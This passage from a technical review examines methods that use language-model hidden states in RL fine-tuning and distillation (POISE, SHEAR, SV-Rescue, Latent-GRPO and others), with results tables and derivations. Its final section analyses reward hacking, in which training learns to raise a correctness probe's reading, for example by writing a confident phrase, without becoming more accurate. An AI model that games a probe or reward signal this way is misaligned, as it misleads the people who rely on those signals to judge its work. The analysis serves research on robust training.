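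Li and colleagues aligned every layer and didn't try aligning only some of them, so their evidence for the middle layers comes from probes. The probes classified whether the lessons in the prompt came from the same attempt or a different one. On the smaller model, accuracy was 79.4% at layer 14 and 70.1% at the last layer. On the larger model, it was 65.4% at layer 18, 66.0% at the last layer, and somewhat higher in between. Probes on output probabilities stayed near 50%.

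A direct comparison of layers comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PHF*. Their teacher sees a reference solution to a mathematics problem. The loss doesn't match hidden states themselves but the way they move from one selected token to the next. If $\Delta h_\ell$ and $\Delta h^{*}_\ell$ are these movements in the student and the teacher, one part of the loss averages

$$1 - \cos(\Delta h_\ell,\, \Delta h^{*}_\ell)$$

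Another part compares the angles between different movements, and a third compares neighboring layers. The baseline matched only the teacher's output probabilities. The scores are averages over three competitions:

| Loss | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities only | 40.83 | 61.89 | 64.26 |
| Plus hidden movements at selected layers | 41.39 | 62.87 | 65.19 |
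| Plus hidden movements at all layers | 43.06 | 63.39 | 65.94 |

Using all the layers worked best at each model size, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from one particular depth. But the differences are small. On the 4B model, all layers beat selected layers by 0.52 points, or about six of 1,080 sampled answers, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. It also doesn't claim that the hidden movements contain information missing from the output probabilities.

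In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two output-based versions of self-distillation, including the one that PHF extends. The gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and the researchers attribute them largely to overfitting or to the transfer of existing reasoning behavior. Any further gains from PHF may have the same weakness.

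Training a student model to match a separate teacher's hidden states can work well or fail badly. In *OPRD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student to match the hidden states of a teacher with the same architecture at selected layers. This method beat the strongest output-based method by 2.7 points on AIME 2024 and trained 1.44 times faster. *LastOPD* (2026) reports that when the teacher and student differed in size, matching hidden states alone raised accuracy quickly at first. Accuracy then collapsed below the student's starting point, even though the hidden states kept getting closer to the teacher's. To fix this, *LastOPD* matches only the last layer and phases that loss out over the first 10 updates in favor of matching token probabilities.

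BuPO's collapse after 50 updates is similar in that training kept optimizing a hidden-state target after it had stopped being a good guide to the answer. *OPMD* (2026) proposes one possible reason: a state close to the teacher's may still be in a form that the student's remaining layers can't use. Its method first converts the teacher's states into ones that improve the student's output, then trains the student to reproduce the converted states. This outperformed output-based distillation for three pairs of models.

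*DistillLens* (2026) tested a loss that trains a student model to match a teacher's logit-lens predictions, applying it at different depths. The loss helped whether the researchers applied it to the first five layers or to the last five before the output layer. Their best result used five intermediate layers, the most that fit in their GPUs' memory. The experiment used distillation without a reward, so it is evidence only about whether intermediate layers can benefit from direct training.

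The most direct test of whether optimizing hidden layers is redundant used small recurrent networks, not language models. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), agents had to track a hidden state, such as a running count modulo 5, to earn reward. An extra loss trained them to predict the true state. On simple tasks this loss added almost nothing, because the networks had already learned to represent the state from reward alone. It helped more on complex tasks and with a weaker learning algorithm.

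On the modulo-5 task, adding a loss for predicting an additional observation raised the reward only from 0.90 to 0.93, but from 0.61 to 0.80 under unfamiliar conditions, so ordinary test scores can miss part of what a hidden-state loss contributes. BuPO's results on unfamiliar tasks don't show a comparable effect. On seven other benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and coding, BuPO beat GRPO by an average of 1.83 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.62 on Qwen3-8B, smaller leads than on the original four.

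## Training experiments that use hidden-state readings to adjust the reward signal

Some methods compute a number from the hidden states, such as a probe's estimate of the chance of success, and use it to change how strongly training reinforces each rollout. Unlike BuPO and Hidden-Align, which train the hidden states directly, these methods apply no loss to a hidden layer, so the gradient still starts at the output and reaches the middle layers through ordinary backpropagation.

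These methods differ in how much the hidden-state reading influences training. Using it as a baseline changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction, using it as a weight changes how much each token counts, and using it as a reward changes which rollouts training favors. Errors in the reading can do more damage when it has more influence.

### Predicting the baseline

GRPO needs several rollouts of each prompt to estimate its baseline. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* shows what this costs. Suppose an update can use $B$ rollouts, with $m$ for each prompt. If the baseline is equally good for any $m$, the covariance of the estimated gradient is

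$$\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between rollouts of the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ is the variation between prompts. More rollouts per prompt mean fewer prompts and a noisier update. If $\Sigma_b$ is a tenth of $\Sigma_w$, for example, eight rollouts per prompt give 50% more variance than two.

The paper's method, POISE, samples only two rollouts per prompt and predicts the baseline with a linear probe. The probe's inputs are the average hidden state over the last few prompt tokens, the average over the last few reasoning tokens, and three averages of the model's output entropy. In Qwen3-4B, the hidden states come from layer 19 of 36. POISE trains the probe to predict the reward of the other rollout for the same prompt and refits it at every update, so the probe estimates how hard the prompt is for the current model rather than whether the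 response it takes as input is right.

Each rollout's baseline must also come from the other rollout's hidden states. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if, for a given prompt, the baseline doesn't depend on the response. Take a prompt with one right and one wrong response, and let $p$ be the probability of the right one. If the probe reads $b^+$ from the right response and $b^-$ from the wrong one, and each reading serves as that response's own baseline, the average gradient on the right response's logit is

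$$p(1-p)\,\big[1 - (b^+ - b^-)\big]$$

Probe readings of 0.8 and 0.3 remove half of the learning signal, and a perfect probe, which reads 1 and 0, removes all of it.

Using a response's own probe reading as its baseline can also change which responses training favors. Suppose a confident and a hesitant way of answering both succeed half of the time, but the probe gives 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Subtracting these readings from the rewards gives average advantages of −0.2 and 0.2, so the model becomes more hesitant without becoming more accurate. If the reading comes from the other rollout instead, both ways of answering get the same baseline on average, and training no longer favors hesitancy.

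In a test of this on Qwen3-4B, training on mathematics raised the average score on seven competitions from 25.8 to 50.1 with POISE, but only to 40.7 when each rollout supplied its own baseline. That variant's use of one rollout per prompt doesn't explain the drop, because another one-rollout variant scored 47.5. It used a probe that read only the prompt, so it couldn't bias the gradient.

The main experiments trained two models on six kinds of task, including mathematics, code and logic. The comparison methods were DAPO with eight rollouts per prompt, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with a second full-size network, and RLOO, which uses the other rollout's actual reward as the baseline. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks:

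| Training | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 58.10 | 49.92 |

RLOO is the most informative comparison because it also uses two rollouts per prompt, so it differs from POISE mainly in not using the probe. On a prompt that the model solves half of the time, RLOO's advantage has a variance of 0.5, because RLOO subtracts the other rollout's reward, which varies as much as the rollout's own. A perfect baseline would give 0.25, and a prediction that is off by 0.15 would give about 0.27. The estimated gradient variance during training was also lower for POISE than for RLOO.

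The gains are modest, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Still, POISE had the highest average on both models, and the researchers chose checkpoints using separate validation data. This is fairly good evidence that hidden states contain information that could help training but that GRPO doesn't use. The model may still use that information when it answers.

The choice of layer hardly mattered. The researchers fitted the probe to every second layer of Qwen3-4B, from 1 to 35, and compared its predictions on new mathematics problems with the model's success rate over eight attempts. The correlation was between 0.807 and 0.834 at every layer tested. Layer 19 had the highest correlation, but layer 33 had the smallest average error. Layer 1 did almost as well as layer 19, so the method doesn't seem to depend on something that only the middle layers compute. However, every version of the probe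 also received the entropy of the output, which was a good predictor by itself, so the test doesn't show how much each layer contributes.

Hidden states gave the probe useful information beyond entropy. With two rollouts per prompt, training reached a score of 46.3 when the probe used only entropy, 48.7 when it used only hidden states from the reasoning, and 50.1 when it used all its inputs. The researchers didn't test a predictor that reads the text of the response, though such predictors matched hidden-state probes in several of the earlier studies.

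They also compared the probe with a separate full-size network on 20 combinations of model and dataset, including the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The probe's predictions correlated better with actual success rates in 18 of them. But the separate network received only the prompt, while the probe also drew on a response, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden states predict success better than a trained network given the same input.

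### Choosing the training problems

Hidden-state readings can also influence training before any rollout receives a reward. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to select and order training problems. Their method, SAERL, reads hidden states at layer 27 of two small models, near the top of both networks.

SAERL first estimates how training on each problem would affect the autoencoder's features. It keeps problems with strong effects, drops those whose effects are similar to those of a problem with stronger effects, and adds the problems that the small model never solves. It then groups the remaining problems by the features they activate, sorts each group from easy to hard, and draws most of each batch from a single group. SAERL uses the same rewards and advantages as GRPO.

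Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 52.6 when trained with SAERL on about 43% of the original problems, compared with 49.5 under ordinary GRPO. It also reached a fixed target accuracy in 42% fewer updates. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 60.0 to 61.9 when trained on problems selected and ordered using the small models.

Some of this gain doesn't require hidden states. Sorting by the dataset's own difficulty labels gave 50.6 on the smaller model, and SAERL's groups are also based partly on surface properties of the text, such as its length. But the method is hard to exploit because Jing and colleagues fix the order before training starts, so nothing the model writes during training can change which problems it gets.

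### Weighting tokens by distance

Even with a better baseline, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) present SHEAR, a method that uses hidden states to weight tokens differently. SHEAR uses only last-layer hidden states, so it tests guidance for intermediate steps, not intermediate layers.

The method compares short spans of text from correct and incorrect rollouts. It treats the hidden states in each span as a cloud of points and measures the Wasserstein distance between clouds, which is the smallest average distance the points of one must move to form the other. For example, the clouds {0, 2} and {1, 1} on a line have the same mean, but their distance is 1 because each point has to move by 1. The measure can therefore detect differences that comparing averages would miss.

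For each group of rollouts, SHEAR works as follows:

1. It divides every rollout into overlapping spans of 100 tokens that start 25 tokens apart.
2. It compares each span of a correct rollout with every span of the incorrect ones, and the reverse, and keeps the smallest distance. A span scores high only if nothing in the opposing rollouts resembles it.
3. It gives each token $t$ the largest distance $d_k$ among the spans that contain it, divided by the average length $\bar n$ of the group's hidden states.
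4. It multiplies the rollout's advantage $A$ by this weight:

$$\tilde A_t = A\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{1}{\bar n}\max_{k:\,t \in S_k} d_k$$

The weights need no labels beyond the final reward. They also never change the sign of an advantage, so every token in a correct rollout still gets a positive advantage.

Weighting advantages by hidden-state readings can change which tokens training favors. Suppose two tokens each lead to a correct answer half of the time, and correct rollouts have an advantage of 1 and incorrect ones −1. After the first token, correct rollouts have a weight of 1.2 and incorrect ones 0.8. After the second, all weights are 1. The average weighted advantage is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 for the first token and 0 for the second, so training favors the first although both are equally likely to lead to a correct answer.

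### Does distance track the quality of the reasoning?

To check whether the distance marks where reasoning goes wrong, Chen and colleagues cut off rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B at many points and had the model finish each truncated rollout 16 times. The share of correct completions estimates how likely the model was to reach a correct answer from that point. When averaged by position in the text, this share fell as the distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96.

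This figure greatly overstates the relationship between distance and success, because both change with position. Within narrow ranges of position, their correlation was only −0.055 to −0.225.

The fall in average success is suspicious. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, its chance after 200 tokens will be higher in some rollouts and lower in others, but it should average 60%. A falling average suggests the mix of rollouts changes with position, for instance because short, correct rollouts finish early and drop out of the later averages.

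The evidence from changes within a rollout is better. When the estimated success rate changed by at least one completion in 16 between neighboring points, its change had a correlation of −0.42 with the change in distance. Many of these changes in success rate must be noise, since two estimates from 16 completions each typically differ by about 0.18 even when the true rate is 50% at both points. But such noise would normally weaken a real correlation rather than create one.

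The paper also reports an AUROC that rises from about 0.65 at small distances to above 0.97 at large ones. This appears to measure how well the share of correct completions identifies the original rollout's outcome among spans at a similar distance, not how well distance itself identifies it. The high value at large distances is unsurprising because they are more common late in the text, where the outcome is often settled.

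### The separation theorem

Chen and colleagues also proved that the distance should increase after a correct and an incorrect rollout diverge. They make three assumptions:

- Up to some position $\tau$, the hidden states of both rollouts at each position are independent draws from the same distribution. After $\tau$, the incorrect rollout's states come from a different one.
- No hidden state is longer than some limit $M$.
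- A cloud of $n$ hidden states with $d$ coordinates lies, on average, within $CMn^{-1/d}$ of the distribution it comes from, for some constant $C$.

Let $\eta = 2CMn^{-1/d}$ be the noise from sampling two clouds, and let $D$ be the distance between the two underlying distributions over a span. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\text{expected distance before } \tau \le \eta, \qquad \text{expected distance after } \tau \ge D - \eta$$

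If $D > 2\eta$, the distance after the divergence is larger on average. A second version of the theorem covers the smallest distance to a group of rollouts, which the algorithm uses. Its proof has a gap because it applies the bound on one cloud's expected error to the expected largest error among many clouds. An extra term could probably fix this.

The main difficulty with the theorem is that $\eta$ is large. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-Math-7B have 3,584 coordinates and a span has 100 tokens, so $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.999, and averaging over a span reduces the noise limit by only about 0.1%. No two distributions within the length limit can be more than $2M$ apart, so the condition $D > 2\eta$ can hold only if $C$ is below about 0.5. Real hidden states may occupy far fewer dimensions, which would make the noise smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

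The first assumption, that hidden states differ after an error, is already most of the conclusion. The theorem adds that a large enough difference is measurable. Hidden states at neighboring tokens are also far from independent, and an unusual but valid route to the answer can be as far from the other rollouts as an error is.

### What SHEAR gained

The main experiments trained three models on mathematics, with three random seeds each. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, with the standard deviation between seeds:

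| Model | GRPO | Weights from entropy | Weights from a process reward model | SHEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 ± 0.8 | 49.5 ± 0.5 | 49.6 ± 1.3 | 51.2 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7 ± 0.4 | 25.1 ± 0.0 | 25.1 ± 0.9 | 26.2 ± 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4 ± 0.4 | 46.3 ± 0.1 | 41.2 ± 2.3 | 46.9 ± 1.0 |

SHEAR gained about 1.5 points over GRPO on every model, and between 0.6 and 1.1 on code. It lengthened training by 7% to 16%.

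However, Chen and colleagues used the test benchmarks to choose the checkpoints. They evaluated each run every five updates and reported its highest average. All methods followed this rule, but it favors those whose scores fluctuate more. Suppose two methods are equally accurate and each has 40 independent checkpoint scores, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for one method and 1 point for the other. Their highest scores would be about 1.1 and 2.2 points above their true accuracy, so the second method would appear about 1.1 points better, which is almost as large as SHEAR's gain. The training curves reduce this concern somewhat, because SHEAR stayed ahead of GRPO after the first 100 to 150 updates instead of leading only at its peak.

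Chen and colleagues also replaced the Wasserstein distance with other measures. Two that compare whole distributions of hidden states worked almost as well. Using the cosine distance between the spans' average hidden states gave a score of 48.37, below GRPO's 48.84. They conclude that a difference in averages is not a reliable guide to reasoning quality. But the gap is smaller than the usual variation between seeds, and cosine distance ignores the length of the average vectors as well as the shape of the distributions. A comparison of averages that takes length into account might have worked.

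The SHEAR experiments lack an important control: training with weights that depend only on a token's position. Distance tends to rise through a rollout, so SHEAR gives later tokens more weight on average. The control would show how much of the gain comes from the hidden states.

### Ranking wrong rollouts

SHEAR can't help when every rollout in a group is wrong, because it multiplies an advantage of zero. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) adds a hidden-state reading to the advantage instead. A steering vector is a direction in the hidden states that changes a model's behavior when added during a run. Here the vector is the average hidden state of correct rollouts minus that of wrong ones, at the layer just above the middle of the network. The researchers compute it once from 500 samples before training.

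Their method, SV-Rescue, measures how far each rollout's hidden states point along this direction, averaged over the second half of the response. It standardizes the scores within the group and adds a tenth of the score to the advantage of each wrong rollout. If $z_i$ is the standardized score, a wrong rollout gets

$$A_i + 0.1\,z_i$$

If at least one rollout in a group of eight is correct, adding the reading can't make a wrong rollout's advantage positive. Before the reading is added, a wrong rollout's advantage is at most −0.38, which occurs when only one rollout is correct. A standardized score among eight can't exceed about 2.65, so the reading adds at most 0.26. When all eight are wrong, $A_i$ is zero and the adjusted advantage depends only on the reading. Some wrong rollouts then get a positive advantage, so the model becomes more likely to repeat them.

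SV-Rescue could be useful if the rollouts it favors are closer to a solution. In six combinations of three models and two mathematics datasets, it beat GRPO by 0.3 to 2.7 points. On code, it scored 2.2 points higher than GRPO with one model, 2.0 points lower with another and the same with the third. A version that also raised the sampling temperature after difficult batches did better on mathematics, but the extra gain can't be attributed to the hidden states alone. The reinforcement learning results have no error estimates.

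Like a probe, the direction may also partly reflect prompt difficulty, because correct rollouts come mostly from easy prompts. Standardizing the scores within a group can't make the direction better at separating a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one.

### Using the reading as the whole reward

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, computed rewards without an answer key. Their method, Latent-GRPO, takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each rollout and scales it to length 1. It computes the center of the group, then recomputes it several times, giving less weight to states far from the current center. Rewards increase with closeness to the final center, from 0 for the farthest rollout to 1 for the closest.

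The idea comes from how responses cluster. In 1,000 responses to one grade-school math problem, the average distance from the center was 0.249 for the 913 correct responses and 1.029 for the 34 incorrect ones. But more than 90% of the responses were correct, so the center would naturally lie among them. The example doesn't show what happens when most responses are wrong.

In effect, the method takes a majority vote among hidden states, and training reinforces the majority answer even if it is wrong. Suppose five of eight rollouts reach the same wrong answer, three reach the right one, and the hidden states for the two answers are at right angles. The first center is 0.53 from the wrong answer's state and 0.99 from the right answer's. After one round of reweighting, the center nearly coincides with the wrong answer's state. The wrong rollouts then get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.77,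 while the correct ones get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1.29.

Latent-GRPO also has to rank rollouts even when they are equally good. If all eight are correct, GRPO with an answer key makes no update from the reward, but Latent-GRPO still gives the farthest one a reward of 0, which discourages unusual but correct solutions.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report better results than with an answer key. On grade-school mathematics, three Qwen3 models trained with the method scored 61.25%, 73.88% and 82.34%, compared with 58.41%, 71.55% and 79.87% when a checking program supplied the rewards. The method was also about twice as fast as using GPT-4o as a judge, though no faster than the program.

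The comparison with the program is doubtful. On the harder MATH problems, the program-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 42.14%, below the 55.63% of the one with 0.6 billion, which suggests a problem with the checker or the training run. In a separate test on five other benchmarks, Latent-GRPO raised the largest model's average from 78.54 to 81.92 but lowered the smallest model's from 39.54 to 37.24. A majority vote is least reliable for a weak model, which could explain the difference, but the smallest model also got worse when GPT-4o supplied the reward.

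### When the model learns to raise the reading

A Stanford student project tested the effect of giving a correctness probe more and more influence over the policy gradient. Using the probe as a baseline was safe, but results got worse as its influence grew. This is what one would expect if training can raise a probe's reading without making the model more accurate.

A probe learns whatever distinguished correct from incorrect responses in its training data. The earlier model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Suppose it also writes a confident phrase in 90% of its responses to the easy problems and 10% of its responses to the hard ones. At a given difficulty, the phrase is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Across all problems, though, 82% of responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 18% of those without it, so a probe that detects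 the phrase would look useful.

If training rewards the probe's reading, the model can learn to write the phrase every time. This raises the average reading from 0.50 to 0.82, but accuracy stays at 50%. The probe was accurate on the original responses, but training changes how the model responds, so the phrase no longer predicts a correct answer.

An answer key doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus $\lambda$ times the reading. In the earlier two-token example, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances of success after each token, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the average readings. The average gradient on the second logit becomes

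$$p_1 p_2\,\big[(q_2 - q_1) + \lambda (s_2 - s_1)\big]$$

If the first token succeeds 60% of the time and has a reading of 0.5, and the second succeeds 50% of the time and has a reading of 0.9, training favors the second, worse token whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.25.

The methods differ in what a rollout gains from its own reading:

| Method | Layer | What the reading controls | Effect of a higher reading on the same rollout |
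|---|---|---|---|
| SAERL | Near the top | Choice and order of problems | None |
| POISE | Intermediate | Baseline of the other rollout | None |
| SHEAR | Last | Size of each token's advantage | Stronger reinforcement if correct, stronger penalty if wrong |
| SV-Rescue | Intermediate | Part of a wrong rollout's advantage | Smaller penalty, or reinforcement if the whole group is wrong |
| Latent-GRPO | Last | The whole reward | Stronger reinforcement, whether right or wrong |

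In all five experiments, training treats the reading as a fixed number. Training can raise it only by making some responses more likely than others, or as a side effect of those updates. If developers also let the gradient flow through the probe, training can change the hidden states directly. In the earlier example with $h = (0.85, 0, s)$, the third coordinate does not affect the output. If training raised $s$ from 1 to 2, a probe that reads $s$ would give a higher score, but the token probabilities would stay at 0.7 and 0.3.

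Refitting the probe on recent, labeled rollouts can limit the damage. Once every response contains the confident phrase but only half are correct, a refitted probe would give a reading of 0.50. POISE refits its probe this way, and the probe's accuracy stayed stable throughout training, although that training did not reward the model for misleading the probe. SV-Rescue keeps its original direction even as the model changes. Latent-GRPO recomputes its center for every group, but without correct answers it can't detect when a group has converged on a wrong one.
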